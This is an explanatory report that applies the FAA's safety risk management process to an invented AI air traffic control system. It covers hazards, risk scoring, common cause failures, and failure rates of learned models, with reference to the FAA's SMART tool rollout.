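# Hazard analysis for an AI air traffic control system under the FAA's safety process

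## What would an AI air traffic controller do, and what already protects aircraft?

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart, on the ground and in the air, and keeps traffic to and from runways orderly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides most of it through a branch called the Air Traffic Organization. Before that branch changes a procedure or installs new software, its staff must do a hazard analysis, which examines what could go wrong and how much risk the change would bring. For an AI that would talk to pilots, or propose what a controller should say to them, the analysis starts with the controller's current job and the protections that would remain if the AI did that job badly.

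### What controllers do

Several kinds of facility handle an airline flight. Controllers at the airport watch through the tower windows, direct taxiing aircraft, decide which aircraft may use a runway, and manage aircraft flying within a few miles. An approach facility covers a wider area, commonly out to 30 or 50 miles from the main airport. Its controllers usually work in a room with no view of the sky, using radar to guide departing aircraft as they climb and arriving aircraft as they descend. The country's 22 en route centres handle the long middle part of the flight, at cruising altitude.

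Each facility divides its airspace into sectors, and one controller or a small team works each sector on its own radio frequency. As an aircraft nears the boundary, the controller passes it to the next sector and gives the pilot the new frequency.

Arriving aircraft come in from several directions, at different speeds and altitudes. The approach controller assigns them headings, altitudes and speeds to bring them into a single line on the final approach to a runway. At 180 knots an aircraft covers half a nautical mile in ten seconds, so a turn that comes ten seconds late visibly disrupts the spacing.

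Separation is the minimum distance that controllers must keep between aircraft. In approach airspace under radar, it is typically 3 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either is enough. En route centres generally use 5 nautical miles horizontally, and controllers leave more room behind large aircraft because of their turbulent wake. A loss of separation can leave very little time to prevent a collision. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 250 knots, the usual US speed limit below 10,000 feet, close a gap of 3 nautical miles in about 22 seconds.

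Controllers do all this by issuing clearances, which here means any instruction or permission given to a pilot. A controller might call a flight by its call sign and tell the crew to turn left to a heading of 270 degrees and descend to 4,000 feet. The pilot repeats the heading, altitude and call sign, which is called the readback, and the controller listens for mistakes. If the pilot says 3,000 feet, the controller corrects it before the aircraft descends that far.

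The readback catches mishearing, but it does little to catch a clearance that was wrong from the start. If a controller means 4,000 feet but says 3,000, a pilot who repeats 3,000 has read the clearance back correctly. The readback would also match if an AI chose the wrong altitude and stated it clearly.

### Protections that work without AI

The software behind the controller's radar display gives two kinds of warning. Conflict alert projects each aircraft's recent movement a short way ahead, then flashes and sounds if two aircraft are about to come too close. It gives some false alarms, partly because the projection can miss a turn that the controller has ordered but the pilot has not yet begun. The low-altitude alert, which the FAA calls minimum safe altitude warning, compares an aircraft's reported height with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. Both warnings go only to the controller's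 position, where someone has to notice the alarm, judge it real and radio the pilot. An AI that took over the radio would therefore raise the question of who acts on the warnings.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is carried on the aircraft and works without a controller. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the delay in the reply. It uses successive replies to estimate the time left until the two aircraft are closest. It first issues an advisory telling the crew to look for traffic. If the aircraft keep converging, it issues a second advisory about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point, telling the crew to make a vertical manoeuvre, such as a climb or a descent. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft goes up and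 the other goes down.

Pilots must follow a TCAS manoeuvre even when it conflicts with a controller's clearance. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told an airliner to descend moments before its TCAS called for a climb. The crew kept descending. The crew of a cargo jet on a crossing path followed their own TCAS and also descended. The two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Now, once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller may not issue an instruction that contradicts it. An AI with access to the radio would need to follow the same rule.

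TCAS also has gaps that matter to an arrivals controller. Many light aircraft do not carry it, and it stops issuing manoeuvre instructions below roughly 1,000 feet above the ground. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided below that limit, at about 300 feet, near Reagan National Airport in Washington, and 67 people died.

The crew is the last protection. Pilots can refuse a clearance that looks unsafe, and they hear what the controller tells everyone else on the frequency. They can see other traffic in clear weather, and airliners carry terrain warning systems. But a crew in cloud will normally fly an assigned heading unless they have a reason to doubt it.

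These layers are not fully independent. TCAS keeps running if a ground computer has a software fault, but conflict alert, the low-altitude alert and TCAS all use the altitude that an aircraft's transponder reports, so one wrong altitude can cause errors in all three. Safety engineers may count a protection as a "control" only if it is already in place and has been shown to work. An analysis of an AI controller has to establish this for each failure it considers.

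### What AI does in US air traffic management

As of early December 2026, the FAA uses AI to plan traffic, and people issue the clearances. Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence competed to build the planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), according to AVweb's *FAA Turns to AI To Ease ATC Strain*. During the competition, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a controller would get a notice, up to two hours before a conflict, to "change one of the airplanes' flight path slightly".

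Air Space Intelligence won the contract, which covers two linked systems, according to the Department of Transportation's announcement of 22 June, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Flow Management Data and Services replaces the decades-old software that the FAA's national command centre uses to balance traffic against capacity. SMART, an addition to it, coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The contract runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million, though some reports attach that sum to SMART alone.

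The FAA switched on SMART on 21 September in the airspace of Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volume and controller staffing. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that specialists in Washington study its output and forward scheduling recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them and controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft.

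Duffy has made the same point in several ways. The week before the launch, he promised "a slow roll into the airspace" for AI that would give controllers information. Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, reported these remarks under a headline saying that AI will assist controllers, not replace them. Wilkinson (2026), in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, reported that he went further at the launch, saying, "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America." That is one secretary's statement of policy and does not bind his successors, though it does describe the tool the FAA bought.

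Members of Congress doubted SMART's testing more than its purpose. On 9 October, more than two dozen of them asked the FAA to pause it, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk management document, the formal record of the kind of analysis described above, and how the models perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as "high-impact" AI, a White House category that requires testing and an independent review. They raised concerns about automation bias, the tendency of people, especially when overworked, to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation.

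Four days later, most of the Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's safety work on the tool. They feared the tool might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", meaning produce false information that looks real. On launch day, Don Beyer of Virginia had called for the tool's immediate suspension. A talk with the FAA's administrator partly reassured him, Wilkinson noted, but he still co-led the October request for a pause.

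The FAA went ahead on 10 November and extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres. Lawmakers had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come first, but only 50 days had passed. To support the decision, the agency said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since September, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. Those figures measure efficiency, but they don't measure how often SMART's recommendations were wrong or show who caught the errors.

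Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor, saying it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, complaining that they had "yet to receive any substantive information" on validation and asking for answers by 30 November. The FAA said it would respond to them directly. A search in early December found no published reply.

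Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, says in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) that there has to be a way to verify and validate what the system is doing. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the same reporters that no other country has a comparable AI tool at work, although Europe's air traffic agency, Eurocontrol, is testing one. The FAA therefore has little foreign experience to draw on.

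### Planning a flow and issuing a clearance

The FAA's fact sheet on *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the tool a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. A planning layer deals with traffic volumes and schedules. It might forecast that too many arrivals will reach an airport at five o'clock and recommend that some flights leave later or take another route. Hours or days can pass before anyone acts on the forecast, and several people see it first. A clearance, by contrast, applies to a single aircraft, and the pilot starts to carry it out within seconds.

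Errors in flow plans and clearances therefore do harm in different ways. A bad flow plan could send more aircraft into a sector than its controller can comfortably handle, or route them towards a storm. That is a safety matter, and the lawmakers were right to ask about it, but a controller still directs each aircraft and can slow the traffic down or turn it away. A bad clearance can point an aircraft at another aircraft or at a hill. The people who might catch the error have roughly 22 seconds, as calculated above, or a minute or two if the aircraft is closing more slowly.

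Duffy's early description, of a notice to a controller about a single flight, would have been closer to the boundary between planning and proposing a clearance. Advice about one aircraft two hours ahead is still planning, but the same advice twenty seconds ahead is a proposed clearance.

### The reference system

A search of public sources in early December 2026 found no published FAA hazard analysis of an AI that issues or proposes clearances. This is unsurprising, since the FAA has announced no such system. To show how the analysis would go, this report uses an invented example, called the reference system.

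The reference system is an AI that handles arrivals in one busy approach sector. It reads aircraft tracks, flight plans and weather, and uses them to compose clearances, which assign headings, altitudes and speeds and finally give permission to begin the approach. It receives aircraft from neighbouring sectors and hands them to the tower in line and properly separated. A human controller sits at the position throughout, with the usual radar display, alerts and radio. The system has three modes, which differ in what the human must do before a pilot hears a clearance.

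| Mode | Who speaks to the pilot | What happens if the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ADVISE | The controller, who may use the AI's proposal or ignore it | The AI's proposal stays on the screen |
| APPROVE | The AI, after the controller consents | The AI does not transmit |
| ACT | The AI, unless the controller stops it | The clearance goes out after 5 seconds (assumed) |

The right-hand column matters most for safety. When the controller is inattentive, all of the AI's clearances reach aircraft in ACT, whether good or bad, and none do in ADVISE or APPROVE. Withholding a good clearance can also be dangerous, because an aircraft that needs a turn and does not get one flies straight on, perhaps through the path of traffic bound for a parallel runway.

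Suppose the sector takes 36 arrivals an hour and each needs five clearances. That makes 180 clearances an hour, or one every 20 seconds. A controller in APPROVE would have to judge each one at that pace, and a controller in ACT would have to spot the rare bad clearance in time to stop it. Either mode would need evidence that human supervisors can do this reliably.

As the FAA describes it, SMART does not work in any of these modes. Even in ADVISE, the most limited mode, the system shows the controller a message for a particular pilot, which the controller may read out immediately.

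This report tests the design against four hazards. In H1, the AI issues or proposes a wrong clearance. H2 is a loss of communication between the AI, the controllers and the pilots. In H3, the AI works correctly on wrong data, such as a false altitude, and the same data could cause the alerts meant to catch the AI's mistakes to miss them. In H4, the AI's performance declines gradually in service as traffic, procedures or equipment change from the conditions in which engineers tested it.

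## How does the FAA turn a proposed change into a hazard analysis?

Most FAA hazard analyses start when an office wants to change something. The office then follows the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), which the Air Traffic Organization (ATO) published in July. The manual describes a process called safety risk management, which has five phases: describe the system, identify hazards, analyse risk, assess risk and treat risk. Many changes need only the first phase, but the reference system would need all five.

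### Why the reference system needs a full panel

The process covers any change that could affect the safety of air traffic services. The office proposing the change describes it and considers whether it could create a hazard or make an existing one worse. If the change follows existing policy and raises no safety concerns, the office records its reasons in a short document and the process ends. Brief runway closures for routine maintenance commonly need only this document. A change with more potential for harm goes to a safety risk management panel, where experts and affected parties work through the remaining phases.

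The FAA lists changes that commonly need a panel, and the reference system matches several. It would be a new system used in air traffic control. A trial on real arrivals would involve running a prototype live in the National Airspace System (NAS), the US network of airspace, airports, equipment, procedures and people that air traffic services depend on. New functions for decision support tools are also on the list, so restricting the AI to ADVISE would not avoid a panel. Local facilities can sometimes use a shorter process that covers only the first two phases, but not for new equipment or systems.

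Later versions of the AI are harder to classify. A modification that makes a system meet its original specification, as ordinary bug fixes often do, is unlikely to need the safety process again if the specification has already been through it. But a retrained model could meet the same specification and still choose different clearances in situations the specification does not mention. The cautious course is to treat each retrained version as a change in function, which commonly needs a panel.

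The panel for the reference system would need controllers, maintenance technicians, software engineers, human performance specialists, and someone who knows how the AI's developers trained it. Panel members are normally FAA employees or representatives of groups such as the controllers' union. Pilots and the AI's developers would usually attend as subject matter experts, who advise but do not decide the risk. Members try to agree unanimously, but a majority is enough. Anyone who still disagrees must explain why in writing.

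The panel judges how risky the change is, not whether the FAA needs it. Its findings go into a safety risk management document, which members of Congress asked about in their October questions about SMART.

### Describing the system

The panel is unlikely to find a hazard in a part of the system that nobody has described, so the FAA requires a description based on the 5M model. The model divides any system into five elements, one of which, "media", is the environment in which the system operates.

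| Element | What it includes for the reference system |
|---|---|
| Mission | Guiding arrivals through one approach sector and handing them to the tower in line and properly separated |
| Person | The sector's controller, controllers in neighbouring sectors and the tower, pilots, technicians, and the engineers who retrain the AI |
| Machine | The AI, its computers and data feeds, the controller's display, the radios, and aircraft equipment such as TCAS |
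| Management | Separation rules, the facility's procedures, and rules on who may change the mode or install a new version |
| Media | Traffic, weather, terrain, runway layout and radio interference |

Problems often arise where these elements interact. Suppose the facility's rules let a supervisor switch the AI from APPROVE to ACT. The switch changes what the controller has to watch for, so the display must show the current mode clearly. A description of the software alone would leave this out.

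The office also has to decide what counts as part of the system. The FAA advises including an element when in doubt. For an AI, the doubtful elements include the training data and the process for producing new versions. Neither directs aircraft, but an error in either could affect every clearance the AI issues, so both belong in the description.

The office may make assumptions to keep the analysis manageable, but it may not assume the result it hopes for. For example, it could assume that the sector takes 36 arrivals an hour, but not that the controller will stop a bad clearance within five seconds, because someone would have to demonstrate that.

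### Separating a hazard from its cause and effect

In the second phase, the panel lists the hazards. It can begin by asking "what if" questions and can also use more systematic techniques. For each hazard, the panel records the cause, the effects and the system state, meaning the conditions in which it analyses the hazard.

Suppose aircraft at the airport usually land towards the west, so the AI's training data include few days of landings towards the east. One cloudy evening, the wind has changed and they are landing towards the east. Traffic is heavy and the system is in ACT. The AI tells a flight to descend to 3,000 feet, where another aircraft is already crossing its path. The two pass 400 feet apart after one crew manoeuvres to avoid the other aircraft.

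The hazard is the clearance to an altitude that another aircraft is using. Its cause is the shortage of eastward landings in the training data. The system state is ACT, with heavy traffic, cloud and eastward landings. The effect is that two aircraft come close enough that a crew has to take avoiding action. "Mid-air collision" should not be entered as the hazard because it is an effect, nor should "poor training data", which is a cause.

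Distinguishing the cause, the system state and the effect helps the panel find remedies. Engineers could remove the cause by training the AI on more eastward landings. The facility could avoid the system state by forbidding ACT when aircraft land towards the east. TCAS might limit the effect to a near miss.

The system state can also greatly change the risk. With light traffic, clear weather and the AI in ADVISE, the same wrong altitude might appear only on the controller's screen. The panel looks for the state that most exposes the hazard and considers how often that state occurs.

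One hazard can have several effects, and the panel records every credible one. An effect is credible if it can reasonably be expected in the given system state within 30 years, the typical lifetime of an air traffic control system. A near miss may be less severe than a collision but still present a higher risk because it happens more often.

### Why a new monitor cannot lower the initial risk

In the third phase, the panel analyses the risk of each hazard. It first identifies the controls, which are the proven protections already in the NAS. The FAA requires the panel to justify each control for that hazard. TCAS would qualify as a control when the hazard involves two airliners well above the ground. The readback would be hard to justify in the example above because the altitude was wrong from the start.

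Suppose the developers plan to add a monitor to the reference system. This separate program would check each clearance against the positions of nearby aircraft and block any that would break separation. The monitor might be the best protection in the design, but it has no record in service, so it is a safety requirement, the FAA's term for a planned or proposed way of reducing risk. The panel has to work out the initial risk as if the monitor did not exist.

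Suppose, for example, that the AI issues 180 clearances an hour, that one in 10,000 is wrong, and that the monitor blocks 99% of the wrong ones. The AI would produce a wrong clearance about every 56 hours of operation, and one would get past the monitor about every 5,600 hours. The initial risk has to reflect the 56-hour figure. The 5,600-hour figure belongs in the predicted residual risk, which is the risk expected to remain once the safety requirements are in place. The panel would need evidence for the 99% before relying on it.

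This rule also affects who reviews the analysis. When the initial risk of a hazard is high, the FAA's independent oversight office must approve the ATO's plan for reducing it. If the panel counted the monitor from the start, the initial risk might be rated medium, and the office might never examine the monitor.

On a strict reading, the human supervisor in ACT is not yet a control either. Controllers are part of the NAS and have long practice in catching pilots' mistakes, but they have no service record of stopping an AI's wrong clearances within five seconds. Until there is evidence that they can, their supervision is a planned protection, like the monitor.

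A safety requirement can count as a control in the next analysis once it is in place and evidence from service shows that it works. If the monitor qualifies, a second AI sector could start with a lower initial risk than the first.

In the fourth phase, the panel assesses the risk of each effect by combining its severity and likelihood on a grid, which gives a low, medium or high risk. A high risk is unacceptable, and the FAA may not introduce the change until the panel finds a way to lower that risk.

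### Choosing remedies

In the fifth phase, the panel decides how to treat each risk. It usually proposes safety requirements, but it can also avoid a risk by limiting the change, for example by allowing ACT only in light traffic. It can also transfer the risk to someone better able to manage it, as controllers already do when they make pilots responsible for keeping clear of an aircraft they can see. The FAA can accept a medium or low risk as it stands, but not a high one, and transferring a high risk is not enough on its own.

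The FAA ranks remedies in what it calls the Safety Order of Precedence. Panels should prefer the remedies nearest the top.

| Rank | Type of remedy | Example for the reference system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design for minimum risk | The AI cannot select an altitude below the minimum safe altitude for the area |
| 2 | Safety devices | The monitor automatically blocks a clearance that would break separation |
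| 3 | Warnings | An alarm sounds when the AI's radar data stop updating |
| 4 | Procedures and training | Controllers switch to ADVISE when thunderstorms approach, and practise this in a simulator |

The altitude limit and the monitor would work even if the controller noticed nothing. An alarm helps only if someone reacts in time. In ACT, a controller who took three seconds to notice and understand an alarm would have two seconds left to stop the clearance. Procedures depend even more on people, who may forget them when they are busy.

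A panel needs specific agreement from managers to rely only on procedures and training against the two most severe classes of harm. The FAA adds that training alone is normally not enough to reduce a safety risk. A course telling controllers not to trust the AI too much might help against automation bias, but the proposal would also need design changes, or devices that catch errors without relying on the controller's attention.

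A safety requirement can introduce new hazards. For example, the monitor might wrongly block a turn that an aircraft needs. A requirement that affects air traffic services may therefore need its own safety analysis.

The ATO must implement every safety requirement it approves, either before the change or along with it. If managers decide to drop one, they must check with the people who attended the panel whether the predicted residual risk still holds.

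### The worksheet

The panel records all this in a separate hazard analysis worksheet for each hazard. The worksheet has 16 numbered columns, shown here as rows and filled in for the eastward landing example. The figures in the last row are assumed.

| Column | Heading | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hazard ID | H1 |
| 2 | Hazard description | The AI clears an aircraft to an altitude that another aircraft is using |
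| 3 | Cause | Too few eastward landings in the training data |
| 4 | System state | ACT, heavy traffic, cloud, eastward landings |
| 5 | Controls | TCAS |
| 6 | Control justification | Airliners carry it, and it works without the AI or the controller |
| 7 | Effect | Two aircraft pass 400 feet apart after one crew takes avoiding action |
| 8 and 9 | Severity, with rationale | One of five grades, from minimal to catastrophic |
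| 10 and 11 | Likelihood, with rationale | One of five grades, from extremely improbable to frequent |
| 12 | Initial risk | Low, medium or high, counting only the controls and stated assumptions |
| 13 | Safety requirements, and whether the ATO plans to implement them | The monitor: yes |
| 14 | Organisation responsible, with a contact | The office that buys the system |
| 15 | Predicted residual risk, with rationale | Low, medium or high, with the monitor in place |
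| 16 | Safety performance target | The monitor blocks no more than one clearance in 10,000 |

The rationale columns let a reviewer see why the panel chose a grade. They would be especially important for an AI, because it has little operating history to support an estimate.

The safety performance target is a measurable goal for checking the predicted residual risk once the system is in service. The FAA tells panels to base it on events less severe than the worst effect. A target of "no collisions" would give no warning before the first collision. Blocked clearances would happen often enough to track, and a rise in their number could show that the AI was getting worse.

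### Analyses for a system the FAA buys

The FAA would probably buy the reference system from a company, as it did with SMART. A purchase takes years, and the design becomes more detailed during that time. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance for System Acquisitions* (2022) therefore requires a series of analyses, each tied to a decision about the purchase. The FAA's Joint Resources Council makes the investment decisions.

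| Analysis | What it adds | When the FAA needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational safety assessment | A first list of hazards, the possible severity of each, and safety goals for the designers | Before it starts to analyse investment options |
| Comparative safety assessment | The likelihood of harm, and a comparison of risk between the options | Before it chooses an option |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | The hazards of the chosen option, and early safety requirements | Before it commits to the investment |
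| Sub-system hazard analysis | Failures within each component | During development, before the system enters service |
| System hazard analysis | Failures in the way the components work together | During development, before the system enters service |
| Operating and support hazard analysis | Hazards in using and maintaining the system | During development, before the system enters service |
| System safety assessment report | The overall safety case, with a table to verify each safety requirement | Before the system enters service |

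For the reference system, the comparative assessment could be the most important of these. The FAA could use it to compare an AI limited to ADVISE with one that can also use APPROVE and ACT, before spending much money on either. The preliminary analysis would then examine the chosen version closely enough for the FAA to write safety requirements into the contract.

The three analyses done during development would reveal different kinds of problems. The sub-system analysis might show that the AI's speech software confuses similar call signs. The system analysis could show that the AI and conflict alert depend on the same transponder altitude. The operating and support analysis might show that a technician could install a model trained for another airport.

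The ATO's safety office approves the operational, comparative and preliminary analyses and the final report. The organisation that manages the purchase approves the three analyses done during development. The people responsible for delivering the AI would therefore approve the most detailed work on its failures, and the final report would be the safety office's main chance to challenge that work.

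The FAA also requires safety work before a system under development goes live in parallel with the existing one, even if nobody uses the new system to control traffic. That would include shadow mode, in which the AI runs on live data but its output reaches neither pilots nor controllers.

The FAA may have replaced the October 2022 edition of this guidance. The 2026 manual cites the guidance without a date, and the safety office has since changed its name from Safety and Technical Training to Safety. Anyone planning a real purchase would need to confirm which edition is current.

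### Who approves the analysis and who accepts the risk

Approving the document and accepting the risk are separate steps. The official who approves the document comes from the organisation making the change and cannot have been a member of the panel. By signing, the official confirms that the panel followed the process and that its findings are complete and accurate, but does not give permission to switch the system on.

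That also requires risk acceptance, in which an official from the organisation that will use the system signs to confirm that they understand and accept the predicted residual risk. For the reference system, this would probably be a senior official in Air Traffic Services, the part of the ATO that runs control facilities. The company that built the AI could not accept the risk on the ATO's behalf. Managers with the money to carry out each safety requirement must also sign for that requirement, and the official who accepted the risk is accountable for monitoring the system afterwards.

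When the FAA buys a system, any of four parties can stop it from entering service. The office running the purchase decides whether the company has met its contract, and the Joint Resources Council decides whether to pay for the system. The official accepting the risk decides whether the system performs safely enough, whatever the contract says. The safety office checks that it meets all the safety requirements. The FAA separates these decisions because the people making them have different goals.

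Some changes also affect parts of the FAA outside the ATO. For example, if pilots needed new procedures for answering an AI, the branch that regulates airlines and pilots would have to be involved. The FAA's *Safety Risk Management Guidance* (2024) covers assessments that involve more than one branch. If another branch has to accept the risk, the agency-wide risk grids apply instead of the ATO's.

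The Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service (AOV), which is part of the FAA but independent of the ATO, provides oversight. The ATO must notify AOV of every planned panel, and AOV may send an observer. Before a change takes effect, AOV must approve any change to separation standards and the remedies for any hazard whose initial risk is high. The FAA is not entirely consistent about those remedies, because it also lists them among the items that need only AOV's "acceptance", which its glossary defines as notifying AOV within 30 days. The rules on signatures are clearer and require AOV's approval.

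But AOV does not have to approve every analysis. If the panel initially rated all the AI's hazards as medium or low, and the system did not change separation standards, the ATO might be able to introduce it without AOV's approval. The panel's initial ratings would then largely determine whether anyone outside the ATO had the power to stop it.

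## How are severity and likelihood scored, and when is a risk unacceptable?

For each effect, the panel scores severity (how bad the effect would be) and likelihood (how often to expect it). It must score severity first, without considering likelihood.

### Five levels of severity

The FAA numbers its severity levels from 5, the mildest, to 1, the worst. In its examples of encounters between aircraft in flight, the level depends mainly on how close the aircraft come to each other.

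| Level | General test | Example in the air |
|---|---|---|
| 5, Minimal | Little or no effect on services and no immediate danger | A traffic conflict develops, but the aircraft do not come unusually close |
| 4, Minor | Someone has to act, with ample time or distance | The aircraft come closer than normal but stay more than 500 feet apart |
| 3, Major | An accident is possible if nobody acts, but it never becomes imminent | The aircraft pass 100 to 500 feet apart |
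| 2, Hazardous | There is little or no time to react, or an accident happens without deaths or substantial damage | The aircraft pass less than 100 feet apart, or collide without a death |
| 1, Catastrophic | An accident kills at least one person | A fatal mid-air collision, or a fatal flight into terrain |

These distances are small compared with the separation controllers must keep. Three nautical miles is about 18,000 feet, so two aircraft could lose most of their required separation and the event might still be rated Minor.

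In the eastward landing example, two aircraft passed 400 feet apart after one crew took avoiding action. This would normally be rated Major. But if the crew had to make a last-second manoeuvre, the rating under the general test would likely be Hazardous, even at 400 feet. The panel can depart from the examples if it explains why on the worksheet.

The FAA's equipment examples show that a system that misleads can be worse than one that stops working. The glide slope is a radio beam that guides aircraft down to a runway. If the beam disappears while an aircraft is in cloud, the crew breaks off the approach, which the FAA rates Minimal. If the beam stays on but misleads the crew, the aircraft could hit the ground, which the FAA rates Catastrophic. Similarly, a controller may notice if an AI stops working, but a wrong altitude may go unnoticed if it is plausible.

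The FAA's agency-wide policy, Order 8040.4C (2023), measures severity by injuries and damage. It rates one or two deaths without the loss of an aircraft as Hazardous, whereas the ATO rates any fatal accident as Catastrophic. The order's scale does not include distances, but panels may use near misses as evidence when predicting accidents. If another branch of the FAA had to accept the AI's risk, the panel could not simply copy its scores from one scale to the other.

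### Five bands of likelihood

The panel calculates the likelihood of an effect with one division:

likelihood = expected number of occurrences ÷ number of exposed operations or hours

It then finds the band that contains the result. The last column below gives each band as an average interval for a single control position that runs day and night.

| Band | Rate per operation or hour | Interval at one position, if the rate is per hour |
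|---|---|---|
| A, Frequent | 10⁻³ or more | 6 weeks or less |
| B, Probable | 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻³ | 6 weeks to 11 years |
| C, Remote | 10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 1,100 years |
| D, Extremely Remote | 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 114,000 years |
| E, Extremely Improbable | 10⁻¹⁴ to just under 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 to 11 billion years |

The FAA derived the likelihood bands from ten years of air traffic data and an engineering standard for aircraft systems, and allowed for growth in traffic. It does not treat effects rarer than 10⁻¹⁴ as credible, which is hard to reconcile with its 30-year test of credibility.

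Suppose a panel expects 12 events in 4 million exposed operations. That is a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per operation, which is Remote. If the effect is Major, the risk's score is 3C.

"Exposed" means the hazard could occur. If a hazard exists only when aircraft land towards the east, the panel leaves out the hours when they land towards the west, because including them would make the rate look lower.

The choice of unit can also change the likelihood category. Panels often count operations at an approach facility and flight hours in large sectors, but for a system that the FAA buys or modifies, they must use operational hours. Suppose the AI issues 180 clearances an hour, one in 10,000 is wrong, as before, and one wrong clearance in 1,000 leads to a Major near miss. This gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ near misses per operational hour, which is Probable. With 36 arrivals an hour, the same near misses come to 5 ×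 10⁻⁷ per arrival, which is Remote. The AI is equally safe in both calculations, so requiring operational hours prevents a panel from lowering the likelihood category just by changing the unit.

A panel could also lower a score by splitting a hazard. If wrong altitudes, headings and speeds each caused a third of those near misses, each would have a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and be scored Remote. In its agency-wide guidance, the FAA warns teams not to divide hazards unnecessarily when their causes, controls and effects are similar.

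The manual also has a table that defines likelihood by calendar interval, where an event rarer than once in 30 years is Extremely Improbable. The table applies only when a change affects all operations in a domain, such as all approach facilities. An event that happened once in 40 years at a single position would have a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only Remote.

### High, medium and low risk

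The panel plots each effect on the risk matrix, a grid with severity across the top and likelihood down the side. Red cells mean high risk, yellow medium and green low. The colours appear in a figure, and the manual's text explains only the cell where Catastrophic meets Extremely Improbable, so the panel has to check the current grid for the colour of a 3C score. It must also use the right grid, because the agency-wide order has seven likelihood bands and its "C" covers 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

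Only a high risk is unacceptable. The FAA recommends reducing a medium risk further and requires the responsible organisation to monitor it. Even a low risk needs a monitoring plan with at least one safety performance target.

High risks can also be discovered in a system already in service. Once the safety office confirms a high risk, the ATO's chief operating officer must either accept temporary protections and the remaining risk or stop the operation. A permanent plan must follow.

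### When one fault defeats every copy

A catastrophic effect that is extremely improbable normally counts as a medium risk. The risk is high if the cause is a single point failure or a common cause failure, however unlikely the panel thinks the effect is.

In a single point failure, the failure of one element brings down the whole system because nothing backs it up. The FAA's example is a pair of redundant devices that share a battery. In a common cause failure, one fault, such as a bug in software that two redundant computers share, disables several components at once. The rule also covers undetectable faults that combine with either kind of failure.

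Suppose the reference system runs its trained model on two computers so that one can take over if the other fails. This protects against a failed processor but not against a mistake the model learned in training, because both computers run the same model on the same data. If one selects an altitude that another aircraft is using, the other will normally select it too, and comparing their outputs will not detect the error.

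If a mistake could cause a fatal collision and nothing independent would prevent it, the risk is high, even if the panel estimates that the mistake would happen less than once in a billion hours. The designers have to add a protection that does not fail in the same way.

The rule might apply to a wrong clearance in one system state but not in another, because only some states already have an independent protection. For example, TCAS can protect two airliners well above the ground, but not two aircraft close to the ground or two light aircraft that don't carry it.

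A second model from another company would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If both companies trained on the same recorded traffic, with few eastward landings, both models might make the same error. A monitor that applies simple separation rules is more likely to be independent, particularly if it uses a separate source of aircraft positions.

### Can a learned component have a failure rate?

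For effects that this rule does not cover, the rating depends on an estimated rate. That is awkward for software, which does not wear out like a machine part. A program that gives a wrong answer for a certain input will usually give it every time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and require a rigorous development process instead.

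Pai argues that a learned model can still have a failure probability, because its inputs occur with certain frequencies. The chance of failure on a random input is the sum of the frequencies of all the inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose the AI always errs in two kinds of situation, which account for 6 and 4 of every 100,000 clearances. Its failure probability is then 10 in 100,000, or one in 10,000.

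This rate depends on the traffic as well as the AI. If a change in the wind made the first situation three times as common, the rate would rise to 22 in 100,000 with no change to the software. A rate measured at one airport or in one season may therefore not hold in another.

Pai's example is a braking aid that uses a camera to spot No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The target is a missed sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and must detect the sign in at least six. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 5 in 100,000, which meets the target.

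But misses may not be independent, since fog that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 images fail together, the chance of missing the sign is 10%, about 2,000 times higher than if misses were independent. Pai states the independence assumption and offers a justification, but the assumption would be hard to justify for an AI controller, which might misjudge the same aircraft several times in a row for the same reason.

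The problem may be worse for language models, which an AI controller might use to talk to pilots. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that their outputs can vary at random and depend on the earlier conversation, which makes it harder to assume independence.

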